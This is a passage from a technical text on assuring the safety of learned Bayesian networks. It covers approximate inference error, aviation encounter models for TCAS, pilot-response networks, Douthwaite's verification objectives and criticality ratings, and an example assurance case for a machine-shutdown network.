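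Other tools, like the one used on the diabetes network, look for a change to the tables that would make a failing network meet its requirement. *Fine-Tuning the Odds in Bayesian Networks* (2021) found that the change can be smaller if it is spread over several tables, and *Finding an $\epsilon$-Close Minimal Variation of Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2023) looks for a change as close as possible to the smallest. The repaired network would pass without any new evidence, so the suggested change is better used as a guide to which entries to measure again.

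### Inference in the deployed system

A proof based on exact inference may not apply if a dense graph forces the deployed system to use an approximate method.

Variable elimination, a common exact method, removes the unobserved variables one at a time. To remove a variable, the software multiplies all the tables that contain it and sums the result over the variable's states. This leaves a new table over all the other variables in those tables. If an unobserved cause has 20 unobserved yes/no effects, removing the cause first creates a table with more than a million entries, while removing the effects first keeps every table small.

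Sparse graphs usually have a good order for removing variables, but dense graphs may not. Limiting the number of parents doesn't guarantee one. For example, if 900 yes/no variables form a 30-by-30 grid with arrows running right and down, no variable has more than two parents, so no table has more than four rows. Yet calculating the probability of the variable in the bottom-right corner, with nothing observed, creates a table of more than a billion entries whatever the order of removal. A learning algorithm that uses BIC could choose such a graph, because BIC penalises the number of table entries but not the amount of computation inference requires.

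The response time also depends on which inputs are available. An observed variable has a fixed value, which makes the tables smaller. When a sensor fails, the calculation may have one more variable to remove, so the system can be slower when it has less information. The developer should time the network on the hardware that will run it, with every realistic pattern of missing inputs.

Rejection sampling, a simple approximate method, generates random cases from the network, discards those that don't match the observed values, and counts how often the outcome occurs in the rest. In the fire detector with the pooled tables, the flame sensor detects 60% of fires. When only the flame sensor reports, the exact probability of fire is 22.9%, which is above the 20% threshold for sounding the alarm. Out of 10,000 random cases, only about 525 will match these readings, so the estimate will have a standard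 error of 1.8 percentage points. About 6% of the time, the estimate will fall below 20% and the alarm will stay silent. With 100,000 cases, this would happen less than once in a million runs.

The sampling error is greatest for unusual readings, as *BayesL* also notes. If a combination of readings has a probability of one in a million, even ten million random cases will include only about ten matches. An estimate of 30% would then have a standard error of about 14 percentage points. Many hazards involve such combinations. With a fixed random seed, a system whose estimate is on the wrong side of the threshold will make the same mistake every time those readings occur.

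This sampling error adds to any error in the learned tables. If uncertainty in the tables already leaves the probability of fire only two percentage points above the alarm threshold, a sampling error of two points could remove that margin. The developer should therefore compare the approximate method with exact inference on the safety scenarios, using a more powerful computer if necessary, and count how many decisions differ.

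If the system needs only a decision, the developer may be able to install the compiled decision diagram instead of the network. Evaluating the diagram takes at most one step per input and involves no sampling. The SAT solver checked this same diagram, so the proof applies to it directly. The developer would have to recompile the diagram after every change to the network's tables, and provide another way to reach a decision if an input is missing.

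## Airspace encounter models: learned networks used as aviation safety evidence

Large passenger aircraft carry the Traffic alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend when it predicts a collision. Real near misses are too rare to test such a system statistically. Dean, del Hierro Mosteiro and colleagues (2022), in *Description of Collision Avoidance Fast-time Evaluator (CAFE) Revised Encounter Model for Europe*, estimate that detecting a change of a fraction of a percent in its performance would take about 1,000 mid-air collisions. Developers therefore simulate millions of two-aircraft encounters drawn from an encounter model, a probability distribution over how aircraft behave when they come close to each other. Many encounter models are learned Bayesian networks.

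An error in one of these networks can make a collision-avoidance system look safer than it is, but it can't directly cause a collision, because the networks are not installed on aircraft. The simulations estimate the probability that an encounter ends in a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The risk ratio is this probability with the avoidance system divided by the probability without it, so a lower ratio is better.

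### From radar tracks to simulated encounters

MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US government-funded research centre, built a model for the FAA that later became the basis for a European one. Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008), in *Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System*, describe how they made it:

1. They collected nine months of data from more than 120 radars, covering about 24 million flight hours. A first filter found 5,156,995 possible encounters. Further filters removed poor-quality tracks, 125,003 formation flights and pairs in which neither aircraft was likely to be in contact with air traffic control, among others. This left 411,867 encounters.
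2. They smoothed each track and filled in a position for every second, because the radars scanned an aircraft only every 5 to 12 seconds.
3. They extracted 16 variables. These include the altitude layer, each aircraft's speed, turn rate and vertical rate, and the horizontal and vertical distances at which the two aircraft passed.
4. They sorted continuous values into bins. Airspeed bins, for example, are mostly 100 knots wide. The 16 variables then have about 450 billion possible combinations of values.
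5. They learned two graphs. The initial network describes the starting conditions and how the aircraft will pass. The transition network describes how turn rates and vertical rates change from one second to the next.

To find the initial network, they used a greedy search that allowed each variable at most five parents. They also divided the variables into four layers and allowed no arrows from a later layer to an earlier one, so the passing distances could depend on the type of airspace but not the reverse. They compared the result with graphs based on expert knowledge and earlier models, using a Bayesian score:

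| Initial network | Arrows | Independent probabilities | Log score compared with the chosen graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen graph | 41 | 24,751 | 0 |
| Simpler graph | 29 | 6,877 | −16,623 |
| Simpler still | 27 | 5,203 | −19,826 |
| Sparse graph | 25 | 1,865 | −57,097 |
| No arrows | 0 | 83 | −499,184 |

The chosen graph clearly fits the data better than the others, but its score is only about 0.04 per encounter better than that of the 29-arrow graph. An average score does not show whether the extra arrows improve the description of the few encounters that nearly end in a collision.

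The chosen transition network has 10 arrows and 7,200 independent probabilities, which the researchers estimated from about 20 million one-second steps. It scored higher than both a 4-arrow graph with 288 probabilities and a 14-arrow graph with 43,200, so the score did not simply increase with graph size.

To generate an encounter, the software draws a bin for each variable, starting with those that have no parents, and then picks a value within each bin. It uses the transition network to produce 50 seconds of flight for each aircraft. Finally, it shifts and rotates the two tracks so that the aircraft pass at the distances drawn earlier.

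Most encounters drawn this way are harmless. Kochenderfer and colleagues therefore suggest drawing small passing distances far more often than they really occur, so that about 17% of simulated encounters would be near collisions without an avoidance system. Each result then gets a weight that corrects for this oversampling. The weight comes from the learned tables, so if the tables make near collisions twice as likely as they should be, the estimated risk doubles.

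### How well the model matched the radar data

Kochenderfer and colleagues tested the model on two encounter features that are not among its variables. In a crossing encounter, the aircraft swap places vertically. In a slow-closure encounter, they are already close together 40 seconds before their closest approach. TCAS behaves differently in crossing encounters and is less effective in slow-closure encounters.

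| Type of encounter | Radar data | 10,000 simulated encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing | 12.46% | 11.42% |
| Slow closure | 0.34% | 0.56% |

The researchers conclude that the model produces realistic encounters. The figures are fairly close, and a model with badly wrong dependences might well have failed this test. But both differences are about three standard errors or more, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. Slow-closure encounters are about 65% too common in the simulation. The researchers set no tolerance in advance, so whether this is close enough is a matter of judgement. They also compared the model with the same nine months of radar data they used to build it. Data from a later month would have provided a stronger test.

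The shortage of crossings may arise because no arrow in the transition network runs from one aircraft to the other. The model is called "correlated" because air traffic control may already have intervened, which can make the two aircraft's manoeuvres depend on each other. But once the simulated flight starts, neither aircraft's turns or climbs respond to the other's, so any coordination between them must come from the initial network.

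The researchers also checked that the probabilities stabilized as they added data. By the end, the largest change was below 0.0001, which suggests that more data of the same kind would make little difference to rows that already have many records. But a row that receives no new records stays the same even if it is inaccurate. The check also can't detect a missing arrow or a badly chosen bin.

### How a missing arrow or a sparse row changes the risk

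A near collision requires the horizontal and vertical distances to be small at the same time, so the dependence between them is critical. Suppose that of 100,000 encounters, 2,000 pass within 500 feet horizontally and 5,000 pass within 100 feet vertically. A network that treats the two distances as independent predicts 2,000 × 5,000 / 100,000 = 100 near collisions.

| Actual situation | Actual near collisions | The network's prediction of 100 is |
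|---|---|---|
| Controllers keep aircraft at different altitudes when their paths cross | 20 | five times too high |
| Altitude errors mostly affect aircraft on the same route | 300 | three times too low |

In both situations, the separate histograms of horizontal and vertical distance would match the radar data exactly. The error would appear only in a check of the two distances together.

The real data contain a dependence like the one in the first row. Kochenderfer and colleagues found that most aircraft that passed within 100 to 200 feet horizontally were more than 500 feet apart vertically, and the learned graph has an arrow from vertical to horizontal distance. Their formula for weighting simulated encounters omits this arrow. The omission may be only a misprint, but anyone who programmed the formula as printed would get a risk estimate that ignores the dependence.

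The risk ratio is less sensitive to such errors than the absolute risk. If an error doubles the number of near collisions both with and without TCAS, the ratio stays the same. But the ratio will be wrong if the error makes one kind of encounter too common and TCAS handles that kind unusually well or badly.

Sparse rows can cause this sort of imbalance. Only 5,719 of the encounters, or 1.4%, were above 29,000 feet. For that layer, the table of horizontal distances has 360 rows, one for each combination of the two aircraft's speeds and their vertical distance, so each row has an average of 16 encounters. The model adds one imaginary record to each of the row's four entries. Suppose a row has 12 encounters, none of which passed within 0.1 nautical miles, and the true share that pass that close is 1%. The table will give (0 + 1)/(12 + 4), or 6.25%, about six times too high. Overestimating the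 danger is not necessarily cautious, because if TCAS resolves most of these extra near collisions, its risk ratio will look better than it should.

The imaginary records also produce manoeuvres that are absent from the data. The tables contain 2,693 one-second steps for aircraft above 29,000 feet that were climbing at 2,000 to 3,000 feet per minute, and every step ended in the same bin or a neighbouring one. With the imaginary records included, about 1.7% of the changes out of this bin lead to a rate that never followed it in the data, such as a steep descent one second later. The simulator treats the new rate as a target, so the aircraft may not reach it immediately, but it still begins the manoeuvre. The 2,693 steps contain less information than the same number of independent observations would, because the researchers interpolated them between radar scans several seconds apart.

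### Pilots who do not follow the instruction

The encounter model describes how the aircraft would fly without a collision-avoidance system. Simulating the system's effect also requires a model of how pilots respond to it. Some earlier studies assumed that pilots were equally likely to respond in every encounter, which is equivalent to a network with no arrows into the response variable.

Another example, with invented numbers, shows why this matters. The two kinds of encounter below are equally common, and a pilot who responds always avoids the near collision.

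| | Lower-risk encounters | Higher-risk encounters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near collisions without TCAS | 1% | 10% | 5.5% |
| Pilots who respond | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Near collisions with the correct response rates | 0.2% | 6% | 3.1% |
| Near collisions if 60% respond in every encounter | 0.4% | 4% | 2.2% |

The average response rate of 60% is correct, but using it in every case gives a risk ratio of 40% instead of 56%, because pilots respond least often when a response would help most.

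Londner and Moss (2018), in *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories*, found a similar effect using real data. They learned a network from 80,955 encounters in which TCAS's first instruction was to climb or descend. They counted a pilot as responding if, within 15 seconds, the aircraft was climbing or descending as instructed at 400 feet per minute or more. By this definition, 56% responded.

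In the learned graph, the response has five parents. The two with the strongest influence are whether the instruction reverses the aircraft's current climb or descent and whether the two aircraft are approaching parallel runways. The researchers then applied the network to encounters from the Lincoln Laboratory model, where its response probabilities averaged 66%. The learned probabilities gave a higher risk ratio than using 66% for every encounter, by 21% when both aircraft had TCAS and by 11% when only one did.

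This is good evidence that leaving out a dependence can make a safety system look better than it is, but the exact size of the effect is less certain. In the simulation, the encounters in which responding helps most are typically head-on. In some of the real encounters behind the same table rows, the pilots could probably see the other aircraft and safely ignore the instruction. The data did not include whether the pilot had seen the other aircraft, so the network may underestimate how often pilots respond when they are in real danger.

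The definition of a response also causes problems. One row of the table gives a response probability of 99.98% for aircraft that are approaching parallel runways and already descending at 500 to 1,000 feet per minute when TCAS tells them to descend. A pilot who just continues the landing counts as having responded.

Londner and Moss also relied on judgement for some choices. They selected a graph that did not have the highest score, partly because it was simpler and easier to use in simulations. Its typical prediction error was 0.39, compared with about 0.50 for a constant probability of 56%, but they measured both on the data used to build the network. They set the probability to 50% for rows without any records. Some rows with few or no records apply to a significant number of the simulated encounters.

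The 56% response rate they found also makes one assumption behind the encounter model harder to rely on, at least for the closest encounters. Some pilots in the 2008 radar data were probably already following TCAS instructions, which would tend to increase the recorded vertical distances. Kochenderfer and colleagues could not identify these cases but expected little bias, partly because they considered the US response rate relatively low.

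### CREME, a European model with a borrowed graph

Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, led the development of a European version called CREME, using data from nine countries. Where the recordings included a TCAS instruction, the developers used an algorithm to remove the pilot's response. Dean and colleagues describe three variants. The one for safety studies compares with the Lincoln model as follows:

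| | Lincoln Laboratory, 2008 | CREME safety variant |
|---|---|---|
| Flight hours of radar data | about 24 million | over 12 million |
| Encounters used | 411,867 | 23,401 |
| Source of the arrows | search and scoring on US data | copied from the Lincoln model, then adjusted |
| Order of sampling | altitude and airspace early, passing distances later | vertical then horizontal distance first |
| Altitude layers | five | six, with different boundaries |
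| Added variables | – | aircraft class, whether controllers are handling each aircraft, distance from a standard flight level |

This variant has less data than its twelve million flight hours suggest, because it uses only encounters in which the aircraft passed within half a nautical mile horizontally, about one for every 500 flight hours. Another table in the same report gives the number of encounters as 23,809. The Lincoln report has a similar discrepancy, with altitude counts in its worked example that add up to 427,367 encounters instead of 411,867. The differences may come from earlier versions of the data, and anyone rebuilding either model would need to know which version is correct.

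CREME's developers put the passing distances first in the graph so that users could change them easily. Dean and colleagues say the reordered graph is mathematically equivalent to the original American one, apart from the change to airspace class. That is true only if they added any extra arrows needed when they reversed existing ones. Equivalence to the American graph is not evidence that the graph suits European traffic, and the report describes no new structure search on the European data.

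The developers' most important judgement was that only luck had kept aircraft that passed within half a nautical mile (about 3,000 feet) horizontally from passing within 500 feet. They therefore moved all these encounters into the 500-foot bin, which gave them many more dangerous encounters for testing a system that only tells pilots to climb or descend. But in the Lincoln data, horizontal and vertical distances depended on each other, so aircraft that pass 2,500 feet apart horizontally may not have the same vertical distances as aircraft that pass 250 feet apart. The developers could test this by comparing vertical distances across narrower horizontal bands.

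Eurocontrol's checks were broader than those reported for the 2008 model. Staff compared 20,000 simulated encounters from another variant with the real distributions, and operational experts reviewed samples for realism. The developers also learned a model from simulated encounters and compared it with the model that had generated them, which tests only the learning and sampling software.

Six outside organisations analysed CREME encounters, mostly with their own simulators, and some found problems. Lincoln Laboratory's feedback, for example, led to changes in how often aircraft climbed or descended too fast. Simulated aircraft still level off less often than real ones, a known weakness that matters because levelling off causes many TCAS instructions. Dean and colleagues suggest that this may be because the two simulated aircraft, much like those in the Lincoln model, do not coordinate their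 movements.

They also compared CREME's risk ratios for TCAS with those from an earlier European model. When both aircraft had TCAS, most of the ratios were below 1.5% in each model. This agreement is reassuring because the earlier model had a different design, but both models produced too few level-offs.

### Current practice and aircraft with little data

Developers use encounter models alongside other evidence. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that combines simulation, stress testing, mathematical proofs, flight tests and monitoring in service. For ACAS Xa, the system designed to replace TCAS, two major development tests included 279 scripted encounters, and an operational evaluation lasted nine months. Other organisations often evaluate a new system independently before standards bodies agree on its specification. The FAA and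 its European counterpart then approve the equipment.

These sources of evidence support different parts of the safety estimate. Scripted flights can show whether the simulator reproduces the behaviour of real aircraft and equipment, but a few hundred of them can't show how often dangerous encounters occur. Stress testing can find a failure even if the encounter model assigns it far too low a probability, but a search for the most likely failure may still depend on the model's probabilities. Monitoring seems the most useful check on the encounter model itself. TCAS and ACAS X broadcast a message whenever they issue an instruction, so researchers can compare later encounters with the model's predictions, although this mainly covers encounters that trigger an instruction.

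Developers sometimes have to model one group of aircraft using data from another. Weinert, Harkleroad and colleagues (2013), in *Uncorrelated Encounter Model of the National Airspace System*, used four weeks of data from 229 radars to model aircraft that are unlikely to be in contact with controllers. Radar gives poor information about aircraft without transponders, and in most cases no altitude, so the researchers used aircraft with transponders as substitutes. An earlier comparison supported this for conventional aircraft, but most balloons, gliders and ultralights fly too differently and need their own models.

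The number of observations can also be misleading. The *Technical Documentation* for Airspace Encounter Models describes a network for air-ambulance helicopters learned from about 2.5 million observations. These were recorded almost once per second over only 758 flight hours, all by a single operator in Massachusetts. The documentation sensibly says not to use the network for other helicopters.

New kinds of aircraft may have no operational record. CREME's drone variant assumes that drones get into conflicts much as piloted aircraft do, because the developers had no real drone encounters to learn from. For air taxis, Airspace Encounter Models still lists every pairing with another aircraft as unknown, undefined or in development. Katz and colleagues say that developers must rely on expert knowledge when data are insufficient. In such cases, simulating encounters under several plausible assumptions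 about how the aircraft fly would be safer than choosing one. For example, if an avoidance system meets its target only when air taxis turn gently, the developer needs evidence that they will turn gently.

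## Building the assurance case for a learned network

A proof about the finished network, a resampling test of its graph and an audit of its data each support a different part of an assurance case. The developer still has to combine them into one argument and identify what is missing. Douthwaite's verification and validation objectives are a useful checklist for this, but they don't provide the argument.

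### Six viewpoints and 100 objectives

Douthwaite groups the objectives into six viewpoints. Douthwaite and Kelly had proposed viewpoints of this kind earlier in 2018 to bring together the concerns of AI developers and safety engineers.

| Viewpoint | Objectives | What it covers | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 21 | Collecting, processing and storing records | All the recorded fires burned in trays of liquid fuel |
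| Model | 17 | The graph, the tables, the meaning of each variable and the network's overall behaviour | The graph has no arrow between two sensors that welding sets off together |
| Computational | 13 | Learning and inference algorithms | The order of the columns determines the direction of an arrow |
| Technology | 14 | Tools, skills and applicable standards | The learning software allows each variable only three parents |
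| Operational | 22 | The environment, maintenance and change over time | A sensor wears out after release |
| Implementation | 13 | Ordinary software and hardware | The controller treats a missing value as a temperature |

Almost every objective is a template with a blank, such as "Establish and justify the accuracy of the parameterisation of [Model]". In the fire detector example, the developer could fill the blank with the flame sensor's table, and would then need evidence that the entry of 0.90 is accurate. The list comes with a diagram for mapping how the parts of a system affect one another, such as which data sets feed which networks.

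Developers should cite an objective by its wording as well as its number. The label DV-1.4 refers to data integrity in the main text of the thesis but to data sufficiency in the appendix. The appendix also uses the same labels for technology and implementation objectives.

Douthwaite considers the list complete because it came from a systematic literature search and at least one objective covers each type of error found there. This is fairly weak evidence, because an objective such as establishing confidence in the structure covers nearly every possible error in a graph but doesn't help a developer find the missing arrow between the sensors.

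### Objectives for the learning algorithm

Six of the computational objectives apply to the learning algorithm. Douthwaite discusses only the first at length, so the right-hand column shows one way to interpret each.

| Objective | Subject | What a developer could show |
|---|---|---|
| CV-1.1 | Necessity | Why the graph or tables should come from data, and why a simpler algorithm would not do |
| CV-1.2 | Dynamics | How the result changes with column order, random seed, starting point and settings |
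| CV-1.3 | Accuracy | How often the algorithm recovers a known network from the same number of records |
| CV-1.4 | Objective | What the algorithm maximises, and whether that could hide a rare but dangerous cause |
| CV-1.5 | Assumptions | Whether faithfulness holds, whether common causes are missing from the records, and why values are missing |
| CV-1.6 | Confidence | Whether the evidence as a whole is strong enough for this use |

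Douthwaite illustrates the necessity objective with tree-shaped graphs. A provably optimal algorithm exists for these graphs, so a developer who chooses a different algorithm should explain why.

Simple counting could do well on all six objectives and still produce the flame sensor's misleading entry of 0.90. That error falls under a data objective, which requires the developer to justify the assumptions made while collecting the records. Other data objectives cover the integrity, precision, sufficiency and accuracy of each data set, and the need for each transformation, such as sorting temperatures into bins. The model objectives cover the assumptions in the resulting graph, the accuracy of the tables and the behaviour of the whole network.

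If experts supply both the graph and the tables, the objectives for the learning algorithm do not apply. Most of the data objectives still do, because Douthwaite counts experts' estimates as data, and experts can contradict one another or badly misjudge a probability.

### Deciding which parts are critical

Applying every objective with equal rigour to every variable would take too much work, so Douthwaite first rates how critical each network is. The rating combines the worst failure that the network could contribute to with its authority over the system's actions. Level 0 is the most critical:

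| Authority of the network | Catastrophic | Hazardous | Major | Minor | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: acts directly, with no outside check | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 1: acts directly, with an outside check | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2: acts as one of a group, with an outside check | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3: only advises | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4: has no role in a safety function | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

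An outside check is any source of information outside the network that can confirm its output, such as another sensor or an operator. A fire detector that discharges extinguishers by itself has authority 0. If a false discharge would be hazardous, the network is at level 0. Requiring a guard to confirm the fire would move it to level 1.

Douthwaite also gives authority 2 to groups of networks that have no outside check, reasoning that the members provide some redundancy. Under the written definition, they would have authority 0. For learned networks, the stricter written definition seems safer, because several networks learned from the same tray fires would all miss the same smouldering fires.

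Variables within a network get ratings too. The developer identifies the outputs that directly drive a safety function, then measures how much each other variable influences them. The measure is a normalised form of mutual information:

$$U(X\mid Y)=\frac{I(X,Y)}{H(X)}$$

*H*(*X*) is the entropy of the output *X*, which measures how uncertain it is. *I*(*X*,*Y*) is the average amount by which observing *Y* reduces that uncertainty. The score runs from 0, when *Y* gives no information about *X*, to 1, when *Y* determines *X*. Each score falls into one of five equal bands, from "negligible" to "very high", and a table similar to the one above combines this band with the severity of an error in the output.

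This measure is an average, so it has the same weakness as BIC. The rare manufacturing defect scores only 0.0016/0.0582, or about 0.03. Any score below 0.2 is "negligible", so the defect ends up at level 4 even if a failure would be catastrophic.

Douthwaite tries to capture the worst case by taking the highest score over the states of the observed variable, but the printed formula already averages over those states. Scoring each state by how much it reduces uncertainty would not help either, because the defect would get a negative score. Discovering the defect makes the outcome less certain, since a 50% chance of failure is harder to predict than a 1% chance.

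A better measure for rare hazards would be the largest change that any state of a variable can make to the probability of the dangerous output. For the defect, this is a rise from about 1% to 50%. Douthwaite describes the published method as a baseline and suggests trying other measures.

### Fewer objectives or weaker evidence

Once the ratings are in place, there are two ways to match effort to criticality. One is to require fewer objectives for less critical parts. DO-178C does this for aircraft software, with 71 objectives at its highest level and 26 at the lowest level that has any effect on safety. Douthwaite suggests these numbers for the model viewpoint:

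| Level | Model objectives | What the developer no longer has to justify separately |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | Nothing |
| 1 | 13 | The choice of structure, the precision of the tables and the basic definition of the model |
| 2 | 9 | Also the assumptions in the graph and the accuracy of the tables |
| 3 | 5 | Also the graph as implemented, the assumptions behind the tables and the scope of the model |
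| 4 | 1 | Everything except confidence in the overall behaviour |

For a learned network, even level 2 means losing a lot of assurance. Hidden common causes affect whether the graph's assumptions hold, and sparse rows affect how accurate the tables are. At level 4, the rare defect would get no separate check, and a test of overall behaviour could easily include no defective machines.

The other way is to keep all the objectives and accept weaker evidence for less critical parts. Douthwaite prefers this because ratings can change whenever the network changes. If a variable becomes more critical, the developer can strengthen the existing evidence instead of starting on objectives nobody has looked at. This approach also records a reason for every decision. The drawback is that there are many objectives. One part of a fairly small system had more than 200, and a network of about 1,000 variables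 could have more than 10,000.

Douthwaite normally prefers deterministic evidence, such as a proof, to statistical evidence, and statistical evidence to expert opinion. This order is reasonable when all three address the same claim, but they often don't. The thesis lists BIC scores as both deterministic and statistical evidence. A BIC score is always the same for the same graph and data, but with 1,000 records, the graph without the arrow from the defect will usually score better. In this case, an engineer's opinion that the defect matters would be better evidence than the score.

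Douthwaite also warns against fixing numerical targets before anyone understands the network, because the same error in a table may be harmless in one network and serious in another. But a developer who chooses the target after seeing the test results can choose one that the network meets. It seems best to work out first how sensitive the decisions are to such errors, then set the target, and then run the final test.

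### A case study on the ALARM network

Douthwaite tried the method on an invented hospital system that monitors patients, summons staff and gives drugs without supervision. It can give morphine for pain and epinephrine for anaphylactic shock, a severe allergic reaction. The design combines features of published systems for satellites and pregnancy care. The system relies on four Bayesian networks, and the one that diagnoses patients is ALARM, the standard patient-monitoring network. Experts drew ALARM's graph, and the case study assumes that simple parameter learning from complete records produced its probability tables.

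The diagram shows that three of the four networks depend on the same data-collection activity, so one mistake on the ward could affect all three. The ratings also reveal variables that are easy to overlook. For example, one pressure reading drives no treatment directly and would start at level 4, but its influence on critical diagnoses moves it to level 0.

Some of the ratings are doubtful, though. The failure analysis rates an unnecessary dose of morphine as hazardous, because an overdose could kill, and traces it to an error in the variable for insufficient anaesthesia. A later table lists that variable's severity as only minor, although Douthwaite's rule is to rate a variable by its worst failure. Douthwaite also reports that the patient's history has a low influence on the diagnosis of left ventricular failure, which puts the history at level 2, with nine objectives. But the printed formula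 and appendix tables give a score of about 0.72, which is in the "high" band. Because an error in this diagnosis could be catastrophic, that score should put the history at level 0, with all 17 objectives.

A more serious problem emerges from the tables for anaphylaxis. ALARM gives it a prior probability of 1%, and its only arrow leads to the resistance of the patient's blood vessels. Resistance is low in 98% of patients with anaphylaxis and 30% of those without it. When it is low, the probability of anaphylaxis is

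$$\frac{0.01\times 0.98}{0.01\times 0.98+0.99\times 0.30}\approx 3.2\%$$

Every other reading can affect the diagnosis only through this variable, so no combination of readings can raise the probability above 3.2%. If the system requires a higher probability before giving epinephrine, it will never give the drug, which the failure analysis rates as catastrophic. With a lower threshold, at least 96% of the patients who receive epinephrine will not have anaphylaxis, and the analysis rates an unnecessary dose as hazardous. A rise from 1% to 3% might justify alerting a doctor, but it does not justify automatic treatment.

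The sample objective for the anaphylaxis variable does not reveal this problem, because it concerns whether a variable with a fixed set of states is the right choice. The developer could provide good evidence that it is and still release a system that can't treat anaphylaxis safely. An objective about the network's overall behaviour could reveal the problem, but only if somebody had first written down what the system must do for a patient in shock.

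The case study is also a limited test of the method. Douthwaite had no real project to apply it to. The interval for the patient's history uses an assumed 50 observations, and its permitted range comes from a different network. Douthwaite acknowledges that this would make the range inaccurate for ALARM. No algorithm learned the graph, and the worked objectives come only from the data and model viewpoints. Douthwaite says the scope of the thesis restricted research on learning and inference algorithms, so the six objectives for learning algorithms remain largely untried.

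### Starting from the hazard

McDermid and Jia (2020), in *Safety of Artificial Intelligence*, describe a way of working that begins with the hazard. Their model has three layers:

1. **System safety.** Engineers identify hazards, derive safety requirements from them and assemble the assurance case.
2. **AI safety.** Developers collect data, train the model and check it against those requirements.
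3. **Software engineering.** Programmers apply coding rules and use tools that look for faults in the code, such as division by zero.

Developers move back and forth between the top two layers as they retrain the model. McDermid and Jia illustrate this with software that learned from hospital records how to treat sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The software used reinforcement learning rather than a Bayesian network, finding a treatment policy by maximising a numerical reward. It chose among five dose levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Sudden large changes in dose can cause dangerously high or low blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat, so the researchers treated them as a hazard and counted how often they occurred. Such changes affected 35% of patients under the learned policy and 2.6% under the doctors' treatment. The researchers then used this result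 to derive an explicit safety requirement for the next version.

The same approach would have uncovered the problem with epinephrine. An engineer who lists "no epinephrine during anaphylactic shock" as a hazard would ask which readings make the system give the drug, and would find that none do if the threshold is above 3.2%.

For Bayesian networks, the checks in the software layer have to cover the probability tables as well as the code, because a learned probability of zero can also cause a division by zero.

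McDermid and Jia also point to AMLAS, an assurance process for machine learning. It builds on a three-stage lifecycle of managing the data, learning the model and verifying it. The sequence helps a developer decide what evidence to produce at each stage, whereas Douthwaite's viewpoints sort concerns by subject and include operation and maintenance. AMLAS seems well suited to a network learned entirely from data. If experts drew the graph, the developer also needs a place in the process for their interviews and disagreements, and Douthwaite's data objectives provide one.

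### An argument for one diagnostic network

The two approaches work well together because the hazard supplies the line of argument and the objectives help to find gaps in it. One example is a network that monitors a machine's temperature, vibration and load, and shuts the machine down when the probability of failure within the hour reaches 20%. It learned from the 1,000 hourly records described earlier, which include 12 failures in the 20 hours above 110 °C. The right-hand column shows what would change if engineers had built the network by hand.

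| Step | Claim | Evidence for the learned network | Evidence for a hand-built network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | An overheated machine can break up and injure people | Hazard analysis | The same |
| Requirement | The machine must shut down above 110 °C | Hazard analysis, supported by the 12 failures in 20 hours | Engineers' reasons for choosing 110 °C |
| Source | The records describe the machine as operators will use it | An audit of the logs, and a comparison of ages, climates and loads with those expected in service | The experts' experience, the way interviewers questioned them and how far they disagreed |
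| Graph | The graph includes the dependences that matter for overheating | Relearning from resampled records with shuffled columns, and a separate check of each rare cause | Review by engineers who did not draw the graph, and tests of its independences on any available records |
| Tables | Above 110 °C, the probability of failure is at least 20% | A 95% interval of 39% to 78% | The spread of the experts' estimates, and their accuracy on cases with known answers |
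| Construction | The released network is the one that this process should produce | An independent rebuild from the archived data and settings | A comparison of the tables with the interview records |
| Behaviour | The network orders a shutdown for every set of readings with a temperature above 110 °C | An exhaustive check or a proof | The same |
| Whole system | A real machine stops when it overheats | 59 heating trials without a miss, which support a success rate of at least 95% | The same |
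| Service | The earlier claims stay true after release | Monitoring of temperatures and failures, with a rule for when to relearn | Similar monitoring, with a rule for when experts must review the tables |

The steps for tables and behaviour need separate evidence because the other readings also affect the result. The learned failure rate of 60% corresponds to odds of 1.5, which is six times the odds of 0.25 at the 20% shutdown threshold. If low vibration is more than six times as common before a safe hour as before a failure, a low reading will bring the probability below 20%, and the hot machine will keep running.

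For the last step, Douthwaite considered using a second Bayesian network to monitor the first, but dropped the idea because the second network would then need assurance itself. Comparing the predicted number of failures with the actual number is simpler and easier to check.

### Testing the weakest inference

The weakest step in this argument is from the requirement to the hazard. Only 12 of the 26 failures in the records happened above 110 °C. Even if the network always met the rule, the machine could still fail 14 times in 980 hours at lower temperatures, or once every 70 hours. The evidence therefore supports a claim about overheating but not the broader claim that the machine is safe. To support the broader claim, the developer needs a requirement and evidence for each of the other causes, or a guard that protects people when the machine breaks up.

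A faulty sensor would weaken even the narrower claim. If the temperature reading is missing in half of the hottest hours, as in the earlier example, and the other readings are uninformative, the network returns the average failure rate of 2.6% and the machine keeps running. The proof remains valid because it applies only when the network receives a high temperature. But if half of the 12 hot failures happen while the reading is missing, the system will prevent only 6 of the 26 failures. Heating trials should reveal this problem if they use the real sensor and get hot enough to make it cut out. Requiring the machine to shut down whenever the temperature is missing would prevent the other 6 hot failures.

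Learning makes the biggest difference at the step from the records to service. Suppose dust at a new site raises the failure rate between 90 and 110 °C from 2.5% to 22.5%. The machine should now shut down at these temperatures, but the network has a single bin for everything up to 110 °C, with a failure rate of 1.4%, and will let it run. If an engineer had set that figure by hand, a reviewer could ask whether it allows for dust. Because the figure was learned, the reviewer has to find out whether any of the records came from dusty sites. If none did, the case should restrict the network to clean sites until the developer has better data.

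The necessity objective is also useful here. A thermostat with its own sensor can enforce the 110 °C rule without a Bayesian network, and relying on it would not require justifying a learned table. Developers could then focus the network on failures that no single reading predicts. The thermostat would also count as an outside check for overheating, which would move a network with a hazardous failure from level 0 to level 1. It would not provide a check on the 14 failures at lower temperatures.

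### Standards for learned and hand-built networks

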